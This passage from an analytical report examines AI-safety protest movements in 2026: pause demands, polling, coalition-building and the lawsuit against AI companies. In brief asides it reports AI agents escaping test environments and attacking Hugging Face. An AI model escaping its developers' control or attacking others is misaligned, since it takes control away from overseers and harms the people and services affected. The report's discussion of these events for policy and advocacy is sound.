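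A law can protect workers who have no union. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a broad California bill on AI in workplace decisions, but in 2026 the state banned employers from letting AI alone decide to dismiss someone. A manager might comply by spending a few minutes reading a list of dismissals drawn up by software and then approving it, unless courts or regulators insist on a real review. An employer can also still replace its copywriters with a chatbot, as long as a person makes the decision. The ban would have done little for Hunter Glenn, the copywriter who marched at Anthropic in July, if a human manager chose to let him go. A union contract that required notice and severance pay might have helped him more.

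### Can companies meet these demands and still build dangerous AI?

A company could train its next model in a data centre with its own solar farm and recycled cooling water, built by union members on good wages. It could also pay the town generously and let no AI system decide whom it dismisses. The company would then have met nearly every demand in this section short of a moratorium, but its model could be just as good at hacking or deceiving its developers as one trained anywhere else. Someone whose main fear is extinction therefore has good reason to regard these campaigns as a distraction.

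But that isn't a failure on the campaigners' own terms. A family whose electricity bill has risen, or a writer who has lost work, can ask for help without believing that superintelligence is possible. These harms would deserve a remedy even if advanced AI turned out to be safe. The campaigners' targets can also grant these demands this year.

Data centre campaigns could also make a later pause easier to verify. Inspectors would need to know where the large data centres are, who owns them and how much power they use. Texas has just collected much of this information for other reasons. Sanders's bill would require quarterly public reports on every AI data centre and let the Energy Department inspect the sites. Neither the Texas data nor the bill would show which chips were training a model, but protesters could ask for that too. New York is still writing its standards, and a campaign there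 could demand that owners of the largest sites keep records of major training runs and show them to state inspectors. The state would have to check that it has the legal power to require this.

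## How does the demand affect a movement's credibility?

The same demand can sound sensible to one audience and foolish to another. The public mostly judges whether it seems reasonable. Lawmakers also want to know who else supports it and whether it will change anyone's vote. Researchers and other staff at AI companies are the most likely to spot a technical mistake, such as a compute threshold that ordinary products passed years ago.

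Most of the evidence is about the public, because pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times.

### Do Americans want a pause?

Most people support a pause when a pollster asks only about that. In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about the Sanders–Casar plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and found 68% in favour and 25% against, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. A year earlier, just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause until there was proof of safety, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, published that survey on its website.

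More people choose a slowdown than a pause when they are offered both. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 30% wanted developers to pause powerful AI until someone could assess its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down for the same reason, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from the same month, also found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

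These results are compatible, because people can support a measure without preferring it to the alternatives. Nearly three-quarters of Bryson Gillette's sample also backed slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have backed both that and a pause. The answers from people who work in AI were harder to reconcile. Heavy regulation was their most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both.

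The table compares these results with questions about other demands. Several come from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute think tank's own survey of an online panel. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) hired the research company SSRS for its poll. 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* gives the dates and sample for Quinnipiac University's poll, and the university's own release is *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

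| Demand | Question, in brief | Result | Poll, sample and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Support an immediate pause until there is proof of safety? | Just under two-thirds support | Bryson Gillette; 2,000 adults; 29 September to 5 October 2025 |
| Pause | Pause, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 30%, 47%, 14%, 5% | Quinnipiac, in El Balad; 1,202 adults; 24–27 September 2026 |
| Pause and superintelligence ban | Support the Sanders–Casar proposal? | 68% support, 25% oppose | Data for Progress, in Common Dreams; over 1,300 likely voters; September 2026 |
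| Superintelligence ban | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI? | 64% say never build it, or only once it is safe and controllable; 30% say never | Bryson Gillette; as above |
| Superintelligence ban | Should companies wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree | AI Policy Institute; 1,007 likely voters; 10–11 June 2026 |
| Safety testing | Support mandatory testing before release? | 71% support, 13% oppose | AI Policy Institute; as above |
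| Independent standards | Must companies meet them, even if this slows development? | 86% support | Quinnipiac University; as above |
| No preemption | May states regulate AI? | 50% until Congress acts, 20% indefinitely, 16% no | AI Policy Institute; as above |
| Local data centre ban | Support or oppose new data centres in your area? | 49% oppose, 21% support, 30% neutral | Annenberg Public Policy Center; 1,330 citizens; 17 February to 20 March 2026 |
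| Local data centre ban | Support or oppose a new one nearby? | 72% oppose | Quinnipiac, in 최; as above |

The question about independent standards comes closest to a demand for audits. It also included a drawback, slower development, which makes the 86% support more convincing than support for a measure that seems to have no drawbacks.

Quinnipiac also found that 81% would put safety ahead of leading in innovation, while 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. A conditional pause would satisfy both wishes, unlike an American pause that left China free to continue.

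### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning data centres in their area and allowing them with no rules specific to AI. Voters preferred the ban by 57% to 21%. When the institute paired the identically worded ban with the option of allowing data centres whose AI would have to follow safety rules, the ban lost by 38% to 47%. Support for the ban fell by 19 points because the alternative was better.

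The improved alternative was a generous package that included security standards, transparency rules and retraining for workers, so a voter could like it for reasons that had little to do with the nearby building.

The change was even larger for AI itself. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but a ban lost to mandatory standards by 21% to 66%. A pause campaigner and an AI lobbyist could both quote this survey accurately, one citing the 63% and the other the 21%. Which figure matters more depends on what lawmakers would otherwise do. While the White House relies on voluntary promises, the alternative to a ban is close to no regulation, so the 63% is more relevant. If Congress seriously considers an audit law, that becomes the alternative, and the 21% is more relevant.

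The survey also described the standards as guardrails that would prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons and prevent AI from evading human control, which assumes that the standards would work. Developers can't yet guarantee that a powerful model won't evade control, and that is the main reason campaigners want a pause. Voters who heard this might have been less satisfied with standards, judging by the 82% who want companies to demonstrate control first.

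A neutral option can change a poll's result too. In March 2026, 65% of people opposed a local data centre in Quinnipiac's poll, according to 최, compared with 49% in Annenberg's at about the same time. But Annenberg recorded 30% as neutral, and if half of them had leaned towards opposition, the total would have been 64%, almost the same as Quinnipiac's. For campaigners facing a council vote, the 31% in Annenberg's poll who were *strongly* opposed matter more, since they are the most likely to turn up.

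### What can a lawmaker learn from a poll?

Telling a pollster that you support a pause takes no effort, and few people will vote on that basis. Suppose a district's 100,000 voters divide as Data for Progress found, with 68,000 in favour of the Sanders–Casar bill and 25,000 against. If 2% of the supporters and 6% of the opponents would change their vote over it, a representative who backs the bill gains 1,360 votes and loses 1,500, a net loss of 140 despite majority support for the bill.

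Polls rarely measure this kind of priority. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, but that is partly a prediction about other people. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a poll in which 76% preferred a local candidate who supports regulating AI. Real candidates also differ on party, taxes and abortion, and AI may not outweigh any of these for voters.

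People are more willing to approve of a campaign than to help it. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) asked participants about a peaceful climate group. Average support was about 70 points, but average willingness to attend one of its events or sign its petition was about 50. The willingness figure is probably too high, because saying you would sign a petition is easier than signing one.

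A lawmaker has good reason to give a full meeting room more weight than a favourable poll, as councillors in New Brunswick seem to have done. A lawmaker can still use polls to judge which demands are safe to support. In the AP-NORC poll of late September, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, a much smaller gap. A Republican lawmaker might therefore find it easier to defend a demand for control than one for a slowdown.

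The evidence on age is less clear. AP-NORC found that 70% of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those over 60. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. The results may differ because young people can be excited about AI and still want it to develop more slowly, or because the two polls recruited people differently. A campaign that assumed either age group supported it could easily be wrong.

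Neither party is widely trusted on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. These results give ambitious politicians in both parties a reason to listen to campaigners, though they don't show which demand to adopt.

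### Do extreme demands help moderate ones?

Some campaigners hope that a group demanding a permanent ban will make a group demanding audits look reasonable. This would be a positive radical flank effect, in which the presence of more radical groups increases support for moderate ones. Others fear that the public will associate the moderates with the radicals and reject both.

Simpson and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. They varied a group's aims and methods separately, whereas earlier research had usually looked at groups that were radical in both.

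In the animal rights experiment, each participant first read about one version of a campaign group. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals, and it either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails on meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it. The climate experiment had a similar design. Its first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year, and its members either marched or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars.

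Radical tactics made the moderate group a little more popular. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate one, which used a different scale. Both increases are about 0.14 standard deviations. Participants seem to have found the moderate group less extreme when they compared it with the violent one.

Radical *demands* had no such benefit. They did not significantly change support for the moderate group in either experiment, and they badly hurt the group that made them. Support for the first animal rights group averaged 4.46 when it wanted better farms and 2.53 when it wanted to end meat-eating. This drop was about twice as large as the one from radical tactics, which lowered support from 3.94 to 2.99. If AI campaigns work the same way, a group that demands an extreme ban to help audit campaigners will lose support without increasing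 theirs.

The comparison has limits. Most Americans eat meat, but most tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, so demanding a pause probably harms a group much less than demanding an end to meat. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban on human-level AI may be closer to the experiment's extreme version. The participants also read about both groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easier to notice. In real life, an AI company could tell lawmakers that all the groups are one movement, and the moderate group might lose support.

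### Ask for a lot, then settle for less

Campaigners might also demand a pause hoping that officials will refuse it and grant an audit law instead. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (Cialdini, Vincent et al., 1975) reports the classic test of it.

*The Door in the Face Technique*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes an experiment in which research assistants stopped people on a university campus and posed as staff of the county's juvenile detention centre. They asked some people to take a group of young offenders on an unpaid day trip to the zoo, and 83% refused. They asked others to volunteer as a counsellor for two hours a week for at least two years, and nobody agreed. When the same assistant then asked this second group about the zoo trip instead, half said yes, about three times the share who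 agreed when asked only about the zoo.

A 2021 replication had similar results. According to SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, the replication's analysis supported the original explanation that people feel they should return a concession. The requester has given up the larger favour, so the other person gives something up too.

That explanation fits governments poorly. A student who agrees to visit the zoo gives up an afternoon and faces no opposition, but a minister who agrees to an audit law has to find money and staff, persuade colleagues and deal with the companies' lawyers for months. Any feeling of obligation to campaigners will probably fade long before the final vote.

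In another of the 1975 experiments, one person made the large request and a different person made the smaller one. Only about one in ten people agreed to the smaller request, fewer than when people heard it alone. AI campaigns often divide their requests between organisations in a similar way. If PauseAI demands a treaty and a policy organisation later asks for audits, the policy organisation has made no concession for officials to return.

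The technique also relies on surprise. The people on campus didn't know an easier request was coming, but officials can read campaigners' websites and often meet them again. Harvard's Program on Negotiation warns that the technique could work less well over time if people detect it. A campaigner who demands a pause only to win an audit law would also have to hide what they really want.

### Is it dishonest to demand less than you want?

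In 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe criticised people who ask for less than they believe is necessary. They wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had met many people who privately wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop but publicly supported weaker measures. They called this lying, even if every individual statement was true, because it predictably gave listeners a false belief.

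Leahy and Gabe thought that softening one's opinion to sound credible was bad strategy. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safety measures as their models become more capable. Many safety researchers praised these policies in public and kept quiet about wanting a halt, which made it harder for others who wanted one to be believed. When Leahy and Gabe asked for a halt, they were told that theirs was a minority view among experts.

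The most popular reply compared this with the minimum wage. Someone who wants $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is easier to win, as long as they don't conceal that they would prefer $20. This seems right, and a simple test is whether an audit campaigner who thinks audits are not enough says so when a lawmaker asks. The campaigner can truthfully answer "no, but they would help". If the campaigner says "yes" instead, the lawmaker may feel cheated when the same person comes back to ask for a pause.

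When PauseAI demanded safety reports from Google DeepMind in 2025, it was honest about its larger goal and said openly that it still wanted a moratorium. Karnofsky was also honest about his preference, admitting that he would prefer an immediate pause even though he feared a badly designed one.

Another commenter worried that Leahy and Gabe's standard would lead people to treat honest disagreement as dishonesty. Some researchers who don't call for a halt may not want one, and an activist can't tell from silence alone whether a researcher disagrees or is hiding their view.

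Still, someone may eventually notice what a witness leaves out. Another commenter recalled a Senate hearing in May 2023, when Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman his earlier description of superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Blumenthal linked the threat to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. The scientist Gary Marcus, also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not stated his worst fear. Altman then spoke of "significant harm to the world" but did not mention extinction. The commenter thought such omissions helped explain why critics dismiss warnings of extinction as marketing. Leahy's bluntness, by contrast, matched what people expect from someone who believes the world is in danger.

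A protest group can be open about its goal and still have a credibility problem if its members want different things. PauseAI's early organisers, for example, disagreed about which models to cover, so a journalist who asked each of them what "Pause AI" meant would have heard different answers. The group could avoid this by telling marchers its official demand and letting them say where they disagree with it.

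### What do AI researchers find believable?

Leahy and Gabe's complaint about researchers' silence is weaker now than in 2023, because more researchers have spoken publicly. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he said many colleagues privately feared that superhuman systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several others supported him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

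Protesters who talk about extinction can quote people who build the technology. This also helps their credibility with lawmakers, who can't judge the technical arguments themselves and have to decide which experts to trust.

But a researcher can share the fear and still find the demand unconvincing. Hubinger also said that the risk from present models is low. A marcher who says that ChatGPT might kill everyone next month would not convince him, but one who wants to stop before models become much more capable might. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who is also worried, said that no single company or country could solve the problem. This supports a conditional pause or a treaty over a demand that only OpenAI stop.

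The "Pacing the Frontier" statement is better evidence of what company staff will publicly support, because so many of them signed it. A protest group that wants their help could start with the statement's request for the means to slow down later, then explain why the group would go further. Staff also know which of a company's excuses are true, so getting the details right matters more with them than with most voters.

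### What if the predicted disaster doesn't happen?

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Nothing on that scale happened, and opponents of environmental regulation have cited the failed prediction ever since. If AI protesters say that everyone will be dead by 2030, they risk giving their opponents a similar example to cite.

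A careful forecast is much harder to discredit. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% over ten years, with the same risk each year. The chance of getting through the first five years safely is then about 95%, so five safe years are only weak evidence against the forecast. A listener who initially thought this forecast and zero risk equally likely should lower their confidence in the forecast from 50% to 49%. If the researcher had said 90%, the same five years should lower it from 50% to 24%.

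Most listeners won't do this calculation, and people repeating "could kill us all by the end of the decade" easily change "could" to "will". Protesters can reduce the damage by giving the probability each time and by not choosing a date to make a demand sound more urgent. But a 10% risk is less dramatic than a deadline, so fewer people might come to a march.

Extinction is an especially awkward prediction for a movement's credibility, because nobody would survive to confirm it, and each year that passes without it looks like evidence for the sceptics. Campaigners could instead predict smaller events that people would live to see, such as a model escaping from a test environment, as OpenAI's models did in 2026. A group that had predicted this in writing could show lawmakers that it understood the technology.

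A successful campaign can also make its warnings look false. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might have misread the new year. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the danger had never been real. If a pause prevented an AI disaster, critics could draw the same conclusion, and voters who had supported the pause might decide that it was no longer necessary.

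The public doesn't seem to have lost patience so far. In September 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, reported in Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, found that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Two years later, 64% of Bryson Gillette's sample wanted developers never to build superhuman AI or to wait until it was safe and controllable. The questions differ, but the results show no sign that two years without a catastrophe had made people complacent.

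The incidents of 2026 did not obviously alarm more people. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that share at 63% in February, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. AP-NORC put it at 64% in late September, after the attack. Pew recorded 16% as unsure, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But many of the people such an incident would alarm may already have been worried.

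## How does the demand affect who joins?

People worry about AI for different reasons, so a demand that attracts one group may offer nothing to another. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A march about extinction alone would leave out many people who are angry about something else.

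Organisers can make one narrow demand and let people support it for any reason. They can also choose a broad demand that each partner interprets for itself, or list several demands so that everyone finds one they support.

### One narrow demand

Stop the AI Race began by asking chief executives, in a single sentence, to promise a pause if their rivals paused too. People on its July march also talked about jobs, rents and the environment, and the organisers didn't have to decide who was right. A marcher who doubted that AI could kill everyone could still want the companies to make that promise.

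A narrow demand gives other organisations little reason to join. A union leader has to explain to members what they would gain from a march, and a pause on new models wouldn't remove the software their employer already uses.

The group has since asked for more, including a local emergency declaration in September and a treaty between the United States and China in November. It has also joined a much broader coalition. One of its organisers, Max Blair, spoke outside OpenAI during the October walkout, according to KQED. A small group can join a broader coalition without giving up its own demand.

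### What each partner wants to freeze

Irreplaceable, which organised that walkout, used the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners:

- the environmental groups Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders, Campus Climate Network and Food & Water Watch;
- the women's groups Women's March and UltraViolet;
- the youth groups Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow and Blue Future;
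- Make the Road States, Popular Democracy in Action, New York Communities for Change, 18 Million Rising and Schools Drop ICE, which work on immigration, race or local organising;
- the union National Nurses United and the consumer group Public Citizen;
- Stop the AI Race and Evitable, which campaign against the race to build more powerful AI;
- Everyday People, Humans in Control, Generation Common Good and the Center for Organizing.

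The nurses mostly object to AI that hospitals already use. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the union accepts that AI could help nurses, but argues that the current systems raise false alarms, miss things a nurse would notice and give worse results for patients from underserved communities. In August the union also demanded that hospitals and elected officials cut ties with Palantir, a data and AI company that it considers a threat to democracy and human rights (National Nurses United, *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir*, 2026).

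The table compares what some of the partners want with a halt to new frontier models.

| Partner | What it wants stopped | Main reason | Would a halt to new frontier models do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | AI that replaces nurses' judgement, and hospitals' ties with Palantir | Patients' safety, jobs and civil rights | No, because hospitals could keep their software |
| Food & Water Watch | New data centres | Water, energy and pollution | Partly, if companies then needed fewer of them |
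| Sunrise Movement | AI companies' influence over politicians | Democracy and the climate | No |
| Public Citizen | Companies regulating themselves | Harm to the public | Only if binding rules followed |
| Stop the AI Race | Frontier development, at every major company | Loss of control and extinction | Yes, if it covered them all |
| Evitable | The race to superintelligence | Loss of control and extinction | Yes, while the halt lasted |

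Irreplaceable put several of these reasons into one sentence: "We will not give up our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives". People can agree with all of it and still have quite different ideas of what a freeze would do. KQED reported that one sign at the San Francisco rally read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", although existing data centres would keep using water during a training pause.

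The nuclear freeze movement, which inspired the slogan, also united groups with little in common. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* describes a coalition of radical pacifists, retired admirals, unions and people who wanted to cut government spending. Randall Forsberg, the defence analyst who proposed the freeze, thought most people stayed away from campaigns against single weapons because the arguments were technical. She expected a simple halt by both superpowers to be far more popular. In 1980, 59% of voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts approved a freeze proposal, in areas that Ronald Reagan carried.

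But Forsberg's four-page proposal specified what would stop: the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of the missiles and aircraft that carry them. An admiral and a pacifist could support it for different reasons, but they wanted the same weapons frozen. A nurse and a Stop the AI Race marcher may want different AI systems frozen, so a government could satisfy one without giving the other anything.

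### Making a freeze more precise

Irreplaceable has since made a more exact demand in court. In November 2026, its education fund and three other groups (Public Citizen, the child safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing and releasing new AI models until there are guardrails, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. They argue that the companies are causing a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights.

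The plaintiffs had to agree on what the court should order but not on the worst thing about AI, and they still have different reasons for suing. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable's education fund, spoke about Americans losing control of their lives and livelihoods. Brooke Istook of Heat Initiative spoke about chatbots that had pushed children towards suicide. The complaint relies heavily on incidents in which AI agents escaped control and on company employees' warnings of catastrophe.

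A precise demand can also lose partners. Most of the walkout's partners are not plaintiffs in the lawsuit, though it has two plaintiffs that were not walkout partners. The partners that didn't join may still have agreed with the lawsuit, since suing takes money and lawyers, while a group can endorse a walkout just by lending its name.

A long list of partners doesn't guarantee a large crowd. National Nurses United has more than 200,000 members, but only about two dozen people came to the San Francisco rally. At Purchase College, north of New York City, the walkout drew dozens of students, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026). To gauge a partner's commitment, an organiser could ask how many members it will bring.

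### Giving every partner an item

With a list of demands, each partner can see what it would gain. Besides its slogan, Irreplaceable has three demands: "a say" for the public in how AI is used, "a stake" in an economy that works for everyone, and "a slowdown" to prevent systems that pose existential risks. Someone worried about jobs can support the group for the stake, and someone worried about extinction can support it for the slowdown.

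Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* puts recruitment before detailed demands. In 2026 the group wants to recruit people who are already angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and what AI is doing to children. In 2027 it wants unions, parents, faith leaders and climate groups to agree on a federal agenda. It plans to press candidates to endorse that agenda in 2028 and to have binding rules in place by 2030.

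This order lets the group recruit quickly but postpones the hardest bargaining. If partners disagree about whether a new law should cover hospital software or only frontier models, they will find out only after their members have started marching together. The timetable may also be too slow for people who expect superintelligence before 2030.

Other coalitions have started with a list of demands. In 2025 more than 90 groups launched the People's AI Action Plan as an alternative to President Trump's AI policy. They included labour, consumer and environmental justice organisations, according to the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. A list like this helps lawmakers find a proposal for their own committee, but they can also adopt the easiest one and say they have listened to the whole coalition.

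### Future extinction or present harm?

The groups most worried about extinction and those most worried about present harms have distrusted each other for years. Days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised the letter, which cited their paper on the risks of large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They objected that the letter focused on imaginary, all-powerful machines and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They also thought such fears made the products look more capable than they were.

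They did agree with some of the letter's recommendations, such as ways to tell real images from AI-generated ones. They also wanted the companies to be responsible for making their tools safe, which is close to Elmore's argument that a pause would shift the burden of proof to developers.

People who put extinction first reply that it is the only harm nobody could repair. A law against biased hiring software would help applicants today, but it wouldn't stop a much more capable system from escaping its developer's control. Their critics can answer that a ban on superintelligence wouldn't help someone jailed because of faulty facial recognition.

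Some of the dispute is about whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. If it does, the two groups are rivals even when their demands are compatible. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but it doesn't show whether lawmakers, who have limited time, would neglect one for the other.

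Campaigners also distrust the people who give the warnings. Public Citizen accused AI companies of hypocrisy for asking the government to act on dangers they were creating. The group argued that any threat serious enough for urgent action also warrants binding rules and independent oversight. It joined both the walkout and the lawsuit anyway, so it can use the companies' warnings against them while still distrusting them.

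Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for its campaigns against facial recognition, has tried to combine the two positions. In May 2024, its *Schumer’s new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman* (2024) criticised a Senate plan for AI as weak on discrimination and civil rights. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei and Altman called for slower development, the group published *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). On this view, a privacy campaigner can doubt Altman's motives and still want a limit on what OpenAI builds.

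The statement opens by noting that AI "doomerism" is going mainstream, and describes the company heads as calling for a "pause". But Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training. This matters to a coalition because campaigners who think the companies have already accepted a pause may stop pressing them for one.

Groups focused on extinction risk have changed their appeal too. The Future of Life Institute now tells the public that AI companies want to replace them at work, and it lists mass unemployment alongside extinction as a risk. In June, Waging Nonviolence (2025) complained that victories over particular uses of AI, such as the one against Project Maven, had not combined into a larger movement. The October walkout was an attempt to build one.

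### When half the recruits have another cause

A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other AI risks or grievances. This is one organiser's impression of one branch, but it is believable for a group that asks people only to support a pause.

The branch accepts these members but keeps its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction. When someone raises another issue, such as data centres, its organisers try to stick to the facts and then bring the conversation back to extinction. This keeps the group's purpose clear to outsiders, although a member who joined over electricity bills may feel that the group uses their support for someone else's cause.

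New members can also change what a group wants. Suppose a group has 200 members, half of whom care most about extinction. A local fight over a data centre then brings in 100 people who care most about their bills. The share who put extinction first falls from half to a third, and if members vote on the next campaign, they may choose the data centre. A group can guard against this by writing its main demand into its rules and running local campaigns separately.

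The opposite could happen if people who come for one reason learn about another. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that at the gathering after the London march in February, people who had come because of current harms reached the demand for a pause by themselves. Someone who was there disagreed, saying that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, and that nobody seemed to change their mind. The organisers had already agreed on the pause before the march. The same person complained that PauseAI's speaker hadn't mentioned extinction, which would have given newcomers little chance to learn about it. PauseAI could settle this by asking new members, when they join and again six months later, what worries them most.

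### Sanders and Bannon at the same conference

According to Common Dreams, the scheduled speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026 included Bernie Sanders, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and the heads of two large union organisations. The Future of Life Institute organised the event. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, had told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which people like Bannon and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

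Bannon and Sanders agree on at least one point. Bannon had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban, and Sanders also wants one. An ally like Bannon can protect a Republican who fears that voters will see limits on AI as a left-wing cause. Lawmakers from both parties had already responded to Jacob Coxon's warning the week before, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

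Campaigners agree less when they have to choose a law. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its signatories include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America and PauseAI. Fathom, the organisation behind California's voluntary audit law, also signed it. Fathom now has much of what it wanted in California, but PauseAI wants a treaty to stop development, so a lawmaker could endorse the declaration in good faith without giving PauseAI anything it wants.

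Unions have a similar difficulty. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that several union leaders stood beside Sanders in April and called for an equitable rollout of AI that puts workers in charge. That demand accepts that AI will be rolled out, while Sanders wants to pause advanced AI. The two demands are compatible if the pause covers new frontier models and the rollout covers existing ones, but campaigners would have to say so.

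### If one party or one funder takes over

The walkout had a narrower political range than the Assembly. None of its 22 partners is a well-known conservative group, and several of them usually work to elect Democrats or progressives. Irreplaceable takes donations through ActBlue, a fundraising platform for Democrats and progressive causes. These ties could help the group in the short term, since Democrats are about to control Congress. But a Republican who might have supported a freeze has less reason to if the freeze looks like the other party's campaign.

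The nuclear freeze movement had the same problem. Its organisers sought support from both parties, but in 1984 the Democrats put a freeze in their platform and their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states to Reagan. Mondale had many other weaknesses, but once a demand is associated with one party, that party's defeat is likely to weaken it.

Irreplaceable's lawsuit has a wider range of participants. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a Republican strategist, had wanted something milder than the Sanders–Casar bill, yet his group joined the lawsuit, which would stop five companies from developing new models. He may have found it easier to accept a freeze that ends once guardrails are in place than a permanent ban.

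Partners may also fear that a funder controls the campaign. The cryptocurrency news site Protos reported in *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* that one of Irreplaceable's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, and that the group names no donors on its website and offered organisers $2,000 a week. The article is openly hostile, many campaigns pay their organisers, and Irreplaceable also has founders from the climate, civil rights and labour movements. But a group that already suspects extinction campaigners of using other people's grievances would want to know who pays for the walkout. Irreplaceable could address this by naming its donors and letting its partners vote on the shared agenda.

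### Partners who leave when they win

A government can split a coalition by giving some of its members what they want. Suppose 300 people call a senator to demand a freeze, and 150 of them care most about jobs, 100 about electricity bills and 50 about extinction. If the government passes laws that satisfy the first two groups, and they stop calling, only 50 callers remain.

Something like this could have happened in July, when the FRONTIER Act's sponsors dropped much of their plan to override state AI laws but kept the part on catastrophic risk. But Public Citizen, which had helped oppose the earlier draft, stayed interested in frontier AI and joined the lawsuit for a freeze four months later.

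A partner may also find that its win doesn't last. Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses in 2026, months after nurses had won a contract with protections against automation, according to *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026). A union official said AI was replacing them in breach of the contract. Nurses in that position have a reason to keep working with people who want to limit the AI companies themselves.

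Campaigners can also tie the items in a demand together. Under Sanders's data centre bill, the moratorium would continue until Congress had met every condition on the list. If Congress dealt with electricity prices first, the moratorium would remain for all the groups, including any that cared only about prices. But a lawmaker who agrees with most of the list may reject the bill because of one item.

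## Which demands are won, and how can a group compare them?

The best-known attempt to measure which protests succeed is William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). Gamson took a random sample of 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945, many of them trade unions, and compared what they wanted, how they organised and what they got. In *The outcomes of social movements*, Giugni (1994) still considered it the most systematic book on the subject.

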